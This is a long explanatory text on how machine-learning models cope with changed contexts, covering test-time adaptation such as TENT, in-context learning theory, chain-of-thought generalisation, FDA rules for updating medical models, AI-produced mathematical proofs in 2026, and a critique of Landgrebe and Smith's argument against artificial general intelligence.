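IRM and competing methods are designed to find one rule that works in every context. The alternative is to adapt the rule to each new context, and how much it can be adapted depends on the data available from that context. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes adaptation methods by the data they need. Fine-tuning needs labelled examples from the new context. Domain adaptation needs unlabelled examples from the new context and the original training data. Test-time adaptation needs only the trained model and the new inputs as they arrive.

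### With labelled examples

The smallest adjustment is recalibration, which corrects a model's probabilities without changing which features it uses. In the earlier flu example, positive results became much less reliable when flu was rare, and recalibration can correct for this using only the share of patients who have flu. A positive result multiplies the odds of flu by 90%/5%, or 18, so if the share is 2%, the odds are 18 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.37. The model should then report a 27% chance of flu instead of the 95% it learned in training. Futoma and colleagues mention that older models relating transfusions to patients' outcomes need recalibration because most countries began removing white cells from donated blood.

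Recalibration cannot repair a rule that relies on the wrong feature. In the two-hospital case, a model that relies on feature B gives the wrong answer for 60% of patients at the new hospital. At best, recalibration could reverse the model's answers, which would still leave 40% wrong. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples from the new hospital, so it can shift the model from feature B to feature A and cut the error to 15%.

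Twenty diagnosed patients would almost always be enough to choose between two features. A network with millions of weights can fit 20 patients in many more ways, most of them useless, so retraining only the last layer may be safer when labels are scarce. Labels are even scarcer for rare diseases. If 2% of patients are ill, a hospital needs records of about 2,500 patients to collect 50 cases.

### With unlabelled examples collected in advance

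Importance weighting uses unlabelled inputs from the new context to decide how much each old example should count. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of input x in the old and new contexts. If P(Y | X) is the same in both, then

R_Q(h) = E_P[ (q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ(h(x), y) ]

The average on the right is over the old context, where labels exist, so a learner can minimise it without any new labels.

The diagnostic rule from earlier misjudges 4% of patients under 60 and 20% of older ones. Patients under 60 make up 90% of patients at the training hospital and 30% at the new one. Each younger patient therefore gets a weight of 0.3/0.9, or ⅓, and each older patient a weight of 0.7/0.1, or 7. The weighted risk is 0.9 × ⅓ × 4% + 0.1 × 7 × 20%, or 15.2%, which is the rule's true risk at the new hospital.

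This estimate is noisier than an ordinary average because it depends mostly on the few older patients. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each example's weight. In this example, 1,000 training records have an effective sample size of 200. If the training hospital had treated no older patients, weighting could not make up for their absence.

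Importance weighting also fails when the relation between inputs and answers changes. In the two-hospital case, features A and B disagree more often at the new hospital, so the training patients on whom they disagree get more weight. But B is right for 77% of those training patients, so weighted training still picks B. The method also needs the original training data, as Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*. A hospital that buys a finished model rarely has that data.

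Other kinds of domain adaptation train one network on data from both the old and new contexts. An adversarial method trains the network to classify the old examples while making its features for old and new inputs hard to tell apart. A self-supervised method adds a task that needs no human labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, and trains the network on that task in both contexts.

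### With only the inputs as they arrive

The best-known method of test-time adaptation is TENT, short for test entropy minimisation. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the probability of class k. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats and a 95–5 prediction has 0.20. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues chose this measure because predictions with lower entropy tend to be right more often, and because corrupting images more heavily raises both the entropy and the loss.

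TENT changes only the network's normalisation layers. These put each feature z on a standard scale, then stretch and shift it:

z′ = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned numbers. For each batch of new inputs, TENT does the following:

1. It computes μ and σ from the batch itself, replacing the values from training. If a new scanner adds 10 to every value of some feature, subtracting the new mean removes the 10.
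2. The network makes its predictions for the batch.
3. TENT calculates how the batch's average entropy would change with each γ and β, and moves them a small step in the direction that lowers it. They make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the others stay fixed.
4. The new γ and β take effect from the next batch.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues compared the error rates of several methods:

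| Change of context | No adaptation | Self-supervised domain adaptation | New μ and σ only | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs to heavily corrupted ones | 40.8% | 16.7% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 18.2% | 11.1% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 71.3% | 38.7% | – | 79.8% |

TENT beat the domain-adaptation method on the first two changes without using any training data. The unadapted network was already wrong most of the time on the last change, and TENT made it worse.

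### How entropy minimisation reinforces errors

Entropy does not depend on the correct answer. With two classes, let s be the network's score, so that it answers "ill" when s is positive, and let p be the probability it gives to "ill". The slope of the entropy is

dH/ds = −s · p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy of a network's predictions pushes a positive score up and a negative score down. If the network wrongly calls a patient ill with 70% confidence, it will then make the same mistake with more confidence.

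All inputs share the same γ and β, so each input also affects the predictions for the others. Suppose TENT could change only one shift, added to every score, and that in a batch of 100 images, 85 score +1 for "normal" and 15 score −1. Each of the 85 pushes the shift up as strongly as each of the 15 pushes it down, so the shift rises. It keeps rising until TENT classifies all 100 images as normal, regardless of how many really are.

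In this simplified case any majority would win. A real network has many scales and shifts, so it can also lower the entropy by separating the classes better. Nielen and colleagues found both outcomes with a network trained on tissue images from one Camelyon17 hospital. At a second hospital, where half the images were normal, entropy minimisation reduced the share classified as normal from 62.8% to 52.4%. At a third hospital, also with about half normal images, the share rose from 85.0% to 100%. The network had already classified more than half of the tumour images there as normal before adaptation, and training then drew them and the normal images closer together.

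The same thing happened with foggy photographs. An ImageNet network labelled 25.5% of them "geyser" before adaptation and 99.3% afterwards, although the true share was 0.2%. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes another way a network can lower entropy without becoming more accurate. It can scale up all its scores, which makes it more confident in every answer without changing any of them.

Nielen and colleagues' remedy divides each input's entropy by how often the network currently predicts that input's class, so the two groups in the example with 85 and 15 images would count equally. Their standard network's balanced accuracy, averaged over all pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals, was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with TENT and 96.5% with the remedy. Camelyon17 suits the remedy because about half its images show tumours. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the remedy's default version scored 48.8% in the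 standard test but 38.2% when the photographs arrived grouped by class.

### Evaluations of test-time adaptation in 2025 and 2026

TENT still does well, on average, on artificially corrupted images. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested it on 15 kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10, each at five levels of severity. TENT raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, from 73.5% to 86.7%. Recomputing μ and σ alone gave 12.2 of those points, so entropy minimisation added little. TENT's gain was 4 points at the mildest level and 25 at the most severe. Each adaptation method in the paper lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes such as slightly altered brightness, where the original network was already at least 90% accurate.

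TENT works less well on real changes of context. Across four collections of medical images, Nielen and colleagues found that it raised balanced accuracy by an average of 0.8 points for one type of network and 0.2 for another. These averages hide large failures, since TENT reduced the network's accuracy to chance on a substantial fraction of the Camelyon17 hospital pairs.

Continual test-time adaptation carries the adjusted network from one context to the next, so errors can accumulate. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse, but their run lasted only 256 batches. *RDumb++* (2026) reports that TENT collapses on long, changing streams, and *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) also describes networks that end up predicting a single class. A simple remedy is to restore the original network at fixed intervals, typically every 1,000 steps. *RDumb++* points out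 that these resets may discard useful adjustments or come too late to prevent a collapse.

Adaptation also takes time. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) tested nine methods under various time limits. A method so slow that it misses half the batches has to be twice as accurate on the rest to match the unadapted network. The method that was usually most accurate without a time limit lost in 211 of 240 timed tests.

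Gains are also small for models that match images with text. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared 15 adaptation methods under the same conditions. On ten specialised image collections, one version of CLIP averaged 55.8% accuracy without adaptation, 57.8% with an early method and 59.4% with the best of the newer ones. On SigLIP, a related model, most of the methods they tested did not beat the unadapted model on those collections. Methods that raised accuracy often made the model less trustworthy, which Sheng and colleagues measured by calibration and stability, among other things.

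### Learning to use the context

TENT adds adaptation to a network that never practised it. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, instead train a network to adapt, using a method they call in-context risk minimisation (ICRM). Each training step picks one context at random, such as one person's handwriting, and draws a sequence of examples from it. The network predicts the label of each example from that input and the earlier inputs in the sequence. Training minimises

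Σ ℓ( h(x_j; x₁, …, x_{j−1}), y_j )

over the positions j in the sequence. The labels appear only in the loss, so the network never receives the answers to earlier examples. In use, it reads unlabelled inputs from the new context one by one, and its weights do not change.

ICRM is still ERM, but on sequences instead of single examples. Gupta and colleagues prove that with no earlier inputs, the ideal ICRM predictor is the same as the best rule for the pooled training data. As the sequence from a training context grows, the predictor's loss approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve with the context given. The proof assumes that the inputs eventually reveal everything about the context that matters for the answer.

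The two-hospital case meets this condition if both hospitals are in the training data. Features A and B disagree about three times as often at the second hospital as at the first, so 20 unlabelled patients would usually be enough to identify the hospital. The network could then follow B at the first hospital and A at the second. ERM on an equal mix of the two would follow A at both, which would triple the error at the first hospital.

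The theorem is more limited for unseen contexts. It assumes that the inputs in each class are normally distributed, with a centre and shape that depend on the context. Suppose that at the only training hospital a blood test averages 0 in healthy patients and 4 in ill ones, and that a new hospital's readings cluster around 1 and 5. Nobody can tell from the unlabelled readings alone which cluster contains the ill patients. The natural guess is the cluster around 5, because averages of 1 for healthy patients and 5 for ill ones are closer to the training hospital's 0 and 4 than to the swapped averages, 4 and 0.

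The theorem covers exactly the contexts where this guess is right, which are those closer to some training context than to any training context with its classes swapped. These contexts can be far from all the training contexts, so averages of 10 and 14 would also qualify. But if ill patients at the new hospital average 1 and healthy ones 5, the guess is wrong for nearly everyone. The theorem shows only that a suitable in-context algorithm exists, and training may not find it.

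Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on four image datasets, always in unseen contexts. The table gives average accuracy after the network is given 0, 25 or 100 unlabelled examples from the new context. ERM does not use these examples, so it has one score.

| Dataset | ERM | TENT: 0, 25, 100 examples | ICRM: 0, 25, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting from new writers (FEMNIST) | 79.3% | 78.1%, 77.9%, 83.3% | 78.7%, 87.2%, 87.8% |
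| Digits at new angles (Rotated MNIST) | 94.2% | 94.1%, 88.0%, 94.3% | 93.6%, 96.1%, 96.2% |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 68.6% | 67.9%, 81.8%, 89.4% | 92.0%, 90.7%, 90.8% |
| Photographs with new corruptions (Tiny ImageNet-C) | 31.8% | 31.7%, 1.6%, 2.1% | 38.3%, 39.2%, 39.2% |

The handwriting result is clear evidence of adaptation. ICRM started slightly below ERM and gained 8.5 points from 25 unlabelled characters by the same writer. Its accuracy for the hardest writer rose from 59.8% to 69.3%.

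On Camelyon17, by contrast, ICRM scored 23 points higher than ERM before it was given any examples from the new hospital, and adding examples made it slightly worse, so the gain did not come from adaptation. Gupta and colleagues think training on sequences produced better image features. The network's design does not explain the gain, since the same design scored only 50.1% when trained without sequences. Most of the improvement on corrupted photographs also appeared with no examples from the new context.

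TENT fell from 31.7% to 1.6% on those photographs, but it succeeded on corrupted images elsewhere, including full-size ImageNet photographs. The results evidently depend heavily on the set-up.

Gupta and colleagues also trained ICRM on sequences that mixed all the contexts. On handwriting, the gain from 25 examples shrank from 8.5 points to 3.5. On Camelyon17 and the corrupted photographs, mixing made almost no difference. Records of where each example came from therefore help most when the answer depends on the context, as it does when two people write the same letter differently. Gupta and colleagues also warn that a network trained with ICRM might adapt to a shortcut that happens to work in a particular context.

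*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions that must hold for unlabelled context to help. The answer must depend on the context even when the input is known, and other inputs from the same context must reveal something about it that the input alone does not. Pure covariate shift fails the first condition, because P(Y | X) is the same in every context. Chest X-rays may fail the second, since Zech and colleagues' network could almost always identify the hospital from a single image. Müller and colleagues also use the summary of the context to detect when a new context is too far from those in training, so the system can switch to a more robust model.

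### Updating medical models after approval

Hospitals eventually learn how their patients fared, so a model could also keep training on new labelled records, which is called continual learning. Futoma and colleagues thought it had enormous potential to solve the problem of changing contexts but posed equally large regulatory challenges. One technical risk is forgetting, where training on recent cases makes the model worse on older kinds. Another is that the model's own warnings may change the records. If staff treat flagged patients early and fewer of them develop sepsis, a retrained model could learn that the warning signs are harmless, much as earlier models learned that asthma protects against pneumonia.

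In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such models as medical devices, and a significant change to a device generally requires a new submission. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains that the law now allows an exception. A company can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without further review.

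FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan describe each intended change, the methods for developing and testing it, and its benefits and risks. FDA's August 2025 version keeps this structure. The methods should cover how the company will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release the update. For example, a company with a sepsis model might plan to retrain it on each hospital's records and release the retrained version only if its AUC on held-out patients from that hospital is at least 0.80. An update that missed this target would fall outside the plan and usually need a new submission.

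Plans are optional, and the guidance is not legally binding. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a plan may cover both automatic and manual updates, whether they apply to a single site or patient or to every device in use. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the labelling should describe what has changed.

Fine-tuning for a new hospital fits these rules well, because some of the labelled records collected for the update can be set aside for testing. TENT would be harder to fit, because it produces a new version of the model with every batch and has no labels for testing it. ICRM poses a different problem, because its behaviour changes with the patient data it receives even though nobody has modified the software.

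The FDA is still developing its approach to newer systems. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before approval and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

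## Language models given new tasks in the prompt

People usually give a language model a new task by changing only its prompt, whereas fine-tuning a sepsis model for a new hospital changes the model's weights. In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with its weights fixed.

ERM can produce a language model that performs new tasks given in the prompt because the rule it selects takes all the preceding text as input. One fixed rule can therefore answer the same question differently when the text before it differs. In Kong and colleagues' analysis of pretraining, such a rule predicts text better by estimating each document's hidden context from the words so far. In-context risk minimisation deliberately trains a network to do this, whereas a language model learns it as a by-product of predicting text.

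### In-context learning as inference over known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had earlier used a similar idea to explain how models learn from a prompt. In their model, every training document has a hidden concept θ that governs how one word leads to the next. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Suppose a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". A model that has learned the pattern of biographies will continue with "Polish", as the language model GPT-3 did. A model that fits its training text perfectly averages over all the concepts that might lie behind the prompt:

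p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

TabPFN uses the same formula for tables. Each example in the prompt shifts weight towards the concepts that make it likely.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give an example with countries and cities. Suppose 90% of the training documents that pair countries with cities list capitals, and the other 10% list largest cities. In each kind of document, 2% of the entries follow the other rule by mistake. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both rules, so the probability of the capitals rule stays at 90%, and the best answer for the USA is Washington. "Australia → Sydney" is 49 times as likely in a list of largest cities as in a list of capitals, so it raises the probability of the largest-city rule from 10% to 84%. With "Turkey → Istanbul" as well, that probability is 99.6%, and the best answer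 for the USA is New York.

Prompts do not look much like training documents. In a biography, "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that a perfectly fitted model still approaches the best possible answers as the number of examples grows, provided each example gives more information about the right concept θ* than the unnatural joins obscure. For every rival concept θ, the condition is

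Σ KL_j(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side sums how well each token j in one example separates the two concepts. The right side is the error from starting an example abruptly and from the markers between examples. If some rival concepts are too similar for this condition to hold, the expected error still falls as each example gets longer.

In experiments on a small artificial language, two types of network learned in context, and this depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. The accompanying theory cannot explain that difference, because it assumes a perfect fit.

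The theory also assumes that θ* has support in pretraining, meaning that it is one of the concepts behind the training documents and has a prior probability above zero. If a task's prior is zero, its probability stays at zero after any number of examples, because each example only multiplies it. According to the theory, a language model given a new prompt selects a task it learned in pretraining. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later versions of the theory with weaker assumptions. One bounds the error by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of candidate components in the model and τ is the context length.

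### Unfamiliar instructions

Tong and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a prompt can fall outside the training data. The task may be new, or the task may be familiar but the instruction new for that task. In Indian English, for instance, "please revert with the numbers" means "please reply with the numbers". A model may be able to draft a reply but have seen "revert" mostly in programming, where it means "undo".

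For a familiar task with a familiar instruction and N examples, their bound on the model's error is

error ≤ β e^(−αN) + ε

Here α measures how well each example separates the right task from its closest rival, β is the total of the penalties that do not depend on N, and ε is the gap between the real model and the ideal one. A single unfamiliar instruction increases β but leaves α unchanged, so enough examples can outweigh it. Suppose the word "revert" favours "undo" by 1,000 to 1, and each example of a reply favours "reply" by 10 to 1. After five examples, the odds are 100 to 1 for "reply".

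If every example carries its own misleading label, the labels' combined effect grows with the number of examples. Suppose the rest of each example favours the correct task by 10 to 1. A label that favours the wrong task by 2 to 1 reduces this to 5 to 1, while a label that favours the wrong task by 10 to 1 cancels the example's evidence completely.

Under strict Bayesian reasoning, an instruction that never accompanied the right task in training would permanently rule that task out. For their result on unfamiliar instructions, Tong and colleagues instead assume that the model extends its judgements smoothly from familiar instructions to unfamiliar ones, which makes the penalty on the right task finite. They acknowledge that the training distribution alone does not determine how large this penalty is.

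The experiments fit the theory loosely. In one, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received up to 50 examples of three-digit addition with "×" in place of "+". The probabilities it gave to the correct digits became steadier as examples accumulated, but kept fluctuating when the symbol varied at random between examples. In another, the model named a sport for each country. With eight examples that could fit several rules, it was right 20% of the time, compared with 60% when the examples pointed clearly to national or traditional sports.

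A model may also infer the right rule without following it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, compared pairs of prompts that differed only in a stated rule or a piece of evidence. They recorded how the difference changed a model's internal state, then added that change to the internal state produced by the other prompt. This restored the original behaviour in 98% of cases for rules and 81% for evidence, averaged over three models, so the models represented what the prompt contained. Yet an answer followed the prompt only if that information had a strong enough effect at the few tokens that decided the answer. Strengthening the effect where it was too weak reversed some failures.

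### New tasks built from familiar ones

If a task has no support, more examples cannot make Xie and colleagues' ideal predictor select it. A model may still be able to carry out the task in steps that do have support. If a plan breaks the task into such steps, Tong and colleagues' bound on the final error is the sum of the bounds for the steps. Ten steps with an error of at most 1% each give a final error of at most 10%, but one badly learned step can make the final error large.

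Researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on six-digit sums and then tested it on seven-digit addition. One way to add 4,512,345 and 3,204,561 is to add the first six digits of each (451,234 + 320,456 = 771,690), add the last digits (5 + 1 = 6), multiply the first result by 10 and add the second to get 7,716,906. The model had extra training on every operation in a plan of this kind. Following a different plan, which included seven-digit additions the model could not do reliably, gave worse results than answering directly.

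In both cases, the experimenters supplied the plan. The theory explains how a system can carry out a new task once someone has divided it into familiar parts, but not how a system would find that division.

### When written reasoning transfers

Current language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analyse when this lets a model solve a task that it has never seen as a whole. In their setting, the training data contain individual steps but no complete solutions. The same model carries out each of the T steps in turn, reading the result of the previous one. Its risk on the whole task satisfies

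R(task) ≤ (Bk / ln 2) · Σ R_i

where R_i is its risk on step i, k is the number of tokens per step and B is the largest possible loss on a token. The ln 2 appears because a model that picks a wrong token gave the right one a probability of at most ½, which costs at least ln 2 in loss. Low risk on the steps therefore limits how often any step can go wrong.

ERM on n examples of each step adds an estimation error of order √(T/n). Treating the steps separately would give a term proportional to T, but one model learns from the examples from every step. Liang and colleagues also construct a problem on which the empirical risk minimiser incurs an excess risk of order √(T/n).

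These bounds assume that the steps in the new task come from the same distributions as the steps in training. If the distributions differ, the bounds gain a term for each step, equal to the most that any candidate rule's risk can differ between the two distributions. Written reasoning can therefore help with an unfamiliar task by reducing it to familiar steps, but it does not help in this way if the steps are also unfamiliar.

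Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to apply sequences of operations, such as reversal or duplicate removal, to strings of symbols. They compared versions that wrote out each step with versions that gave only the final answer.

| Training tasks | Steps written out? | 3-step test | 5-step test | 9-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 79.3% |
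| Three and five steps | Yes | 100% | 97.9% | 90.4% |
| One step | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| Three steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 5.1% |
| Three and five steps | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 5.7% |

Writing out the steps made a large difference, but the model trained on single steps still did much worse on long tasks than accumulating errors would predict. If its errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, 91.8% accuracy on three steps would imply about 77% on nine, but the actual figure was 22.3%. The steps themselves probably differed from those in training, because the text of a nine-step task also listed the operations still to come. Training on short chains reduced the loss of accuracy.

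The format of the steps also affected accuracy. When Liang and colleagues stopped the model from restating its current string and the remaining operations, average accuracy on seven-step tasks fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

### Shortcuts in a reasoning trace

A model that writes out its reasoning can read everything it has written, including parts irrelevant to the current step. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether this is harmful. They trained small networks to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the steps give 4, then 6 (the last digit of 16), then 7. One network read all its earlier work, while the other opened a fresh context for each subtask, such as double(2), and passed back only the answer.

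Both networks had the same design and learned from the same computations. On new expressions like those in training, the isolated network needed fewer examples, but the full-trace network caught up. Yang and colleagues explain this with a description-length bound like Wilson's. A full-trace network can imitate an isolated one with a modest increase in complexity, so its guarantee on the training distribution is only slightly weaker.

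The two networks differed sharply on longer computations. The table gives accuracy by trace length, measured as a multiple of the longest trace allowed in training.

| Trace length | Isolated subtasks | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

To find out what the full-trace network had learned, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one, a value from deep inside the computation always equalled the final answer. The full-trace network scored 100% on expressions similar to those in training but 7.0% once the two values differed, and in 92.7% of cases it gave the planted value. The isolated network, which did not receive that value, scored 87.3%. Across six such shortcuts, the full-trace network scored between 0.3% and 14.7% when the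 shortcut no longer held, and the isolated network scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

Simplicity bias accounts for this result, because copying a number is a shorter rule than computing it. Yang and colleagues prove that if a network fits the training data with a rule shorter than any rule that uses only the subtask, it will get some subtask from training wrong when the surrounding text changes.

Isolation's guarantee covers only subtasks that appeared in training, and the isolated network's accuracy fell on the longest traces, where some subtasks were longer than any the network was trained on. Isolation also requires someone to know what information each subtask needs, much as labelling the background in Waterbirds required knowledge of the task. Liang and colleagues' model did worse when it lost information that the next step required, and Yang and colleagues' model did worse when it had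 access to information that the next step should ignore. These networks were tiny and trained from scratch, so the experiments do not measure how often large pretrained models rely on such shortcuts.

### Familiar problems with altered rules

Another way to test whether a model follows its prompt is to change the rules of a familiar activity. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) uses a football shoot-out in which two teams take five shots each. In some versions a team scores by missing the net, or the team with the lowest score wins. The models had to read a commentary and name the winner. In the version where misses score, a model that counted goals by the usual rules would be right only when the teams tied, which is about a quarter of the time.

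The 14 models that Albright and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are for earlier systems. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem before answering. The other models are listed by price.

| Models | Usual rules | Misses score | Usual rules, three examples given | Misses score, three examples given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | 98.8% | 95.6% | 91.8% | 90.6% |
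| More expensive | 93.7% | 84.6% | 75.3% | 64.9% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 91.0% |

Most of these models followed the altered rule most of the time. The worst, Gemma 2 27B, fell from 81% under the usual rules to 48% under the altered one. The two reasoning models made no mistakes on any version of the test without examples, so the test was already too easy to distinguish them from newer models.

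Worked examples made the models less accurate, although they should have made the task clearer. This may be partly because Albright and colleagues drew the questions for this condition from the harder half of the original set. Harder questions cannot explain the drop for the reasoning models, which had answered every question correctly. Accuracy also fell under the usual rules, so the altered rules cannot be the whole cause. Albright and colleagues suggest that the format was unfamiliar, but they did not test this.

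### Proofs of long-open problems

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that had no existing solutions to learn from. One was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns how many bits of a random string a quantum computer must look at to answer a yes-or-no question. After T looks, the probability that the computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture is that every such polynomial of degree d and variance v has a bit whose influence (how much the value changes when the bit flips) is at least a fixed power of v/d. An ordinary computer can then read the influential bits one after another until the answer is nearly settled. For most strings, a quantum computer therefore cannot need exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one.

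The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) adds that human experts have gone through and understood the proof.

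*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) lists AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. It also reports OpenAI's proof that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^(9/4). This result surprised Aaronson most, because he had not expected a proof of any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP. His *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* describes earlier results, including a disproof of Connes' rigidity conjecture and a theorem about quantum games.

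A model could not have retrieved these proofs from its training data, so a model can have low error on new problems without having seen the answers. The proofs do fit the idea of a new task built from familiar parts. PSI credits earlier ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, and four researchers at Stanford had proved a special case in August 2026. After reading the full proof, those four wrote that it "draws on and extends several lines of work". Even if the parts were familiar, the system must have found how to combine them, whereas people did this in Tong and colleagues' experiments.

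Mathematics suits this kind of transfer because what counts as a correct proof does not change between contexts (there is no concept shift), and because a checker can stop errors from accumulating. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting all the steps right in a chain of 1,000 is about one in 23,000. If it can check each step and retry the wrong ones, it needs about 1,010 attempted steps on average to complete the chain. No comparable checker can verify a diagnosis at a new hospital before the patient's outcome is known.

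The published proofs also do not give a success rate, because nobody has counted the failures. Aaronson was surprised that the conjecture was missing from a large set of results OpenAI released in October, and he assumes the company had tried it. He does not know how much of PSI's success came from the model and how much from the system around it.

### Can anyone sample human environments adequately?

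Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no amount of progress on such tasks can lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that matches people's general intelligence. Machine learning relies on the i.i.d. assumption, but they argue that human beings and their surroundings are complex systems that keep producing situations outside any earlier distribution. Low error in training and testing therefore gives "no guarantee as to future performance". They infer that nobody can ever adequately sample the situations human intelligence deals with, and that no machine will master them.

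Such systems are called non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5%. After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have an average of about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

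Landgrebe and Smith are right that the usual guarantee no longer holds once the distribution changes. But this leaves the error in the new context unknown and doesn't show that it must be high. In the two-hospital case, the rule that followed feature A did equally well at both hospitals. Other assumptions, such as the sparsity condition of Aaronson, Lee and Li, can also provide a guarantee when the i.i.d. assumption fails.

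The argument gets from "no guarantee" to "cannot" only if nothing useful stays stable from one human situation to the next, and non-ergodicity does not establish this. In Peters' gamble, a player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the two multipliers and their probabilities never change, so anyone who recorded a few hundred rounds could learn them and predict the typical player's ruin. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and answer that real complex systems lack such recurrent patterns, so the simple example does not generalise to them.

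That is an empirical claim, and the evidence is mixed. Landgrebe and Smith count all of inanimate nature as complex, including the atmosphere. Yet learned weather models now beat a leading physics-based system on many cyclones, though they do worse than it on record-breaking weather. Human language is closer to Landgrebe and Smith's concern, and Koh and colleagues found no appreciable loss of accuracy on reviews by new users. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems are possible for limited purposes. If so, how far such models can go is a matter of degree, and a general argument about sampling cannot settle it.

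The argument also seems to apply to people, whose experience is a small sample of a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to new situations without any preparation, and that intelligence is this ability. They accept that the brain is physical, but claim that nobody could obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to model it. Their conclusion then depends on the claim that what brains do cannot be modelled mathematically, and the failure of the i.i.d. assumption adds little to it. A learned system also does not need to model every particle in the brain if it can respond well enough by other means.

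Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of benchmarks is stronger. They cite an OpenAI audit that found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that the test had leaked into their training data. Landgrebe and Smith concede that such flaws prevent a test from establishing a capability but don't show that the capability is absent.

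Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on fresh tests because they cannot handle sequences of tokens absent from their training material. The proofs of 2026 contradict that prediction as stated. Landgrebe and Smith could still reply that mathematics is not a complex system but a "logic system", their term for a system whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Their remaining claim would be about things like open-ended conversation and practical skill, where the right response depends on people's shifting intentions and no program can check the answer.
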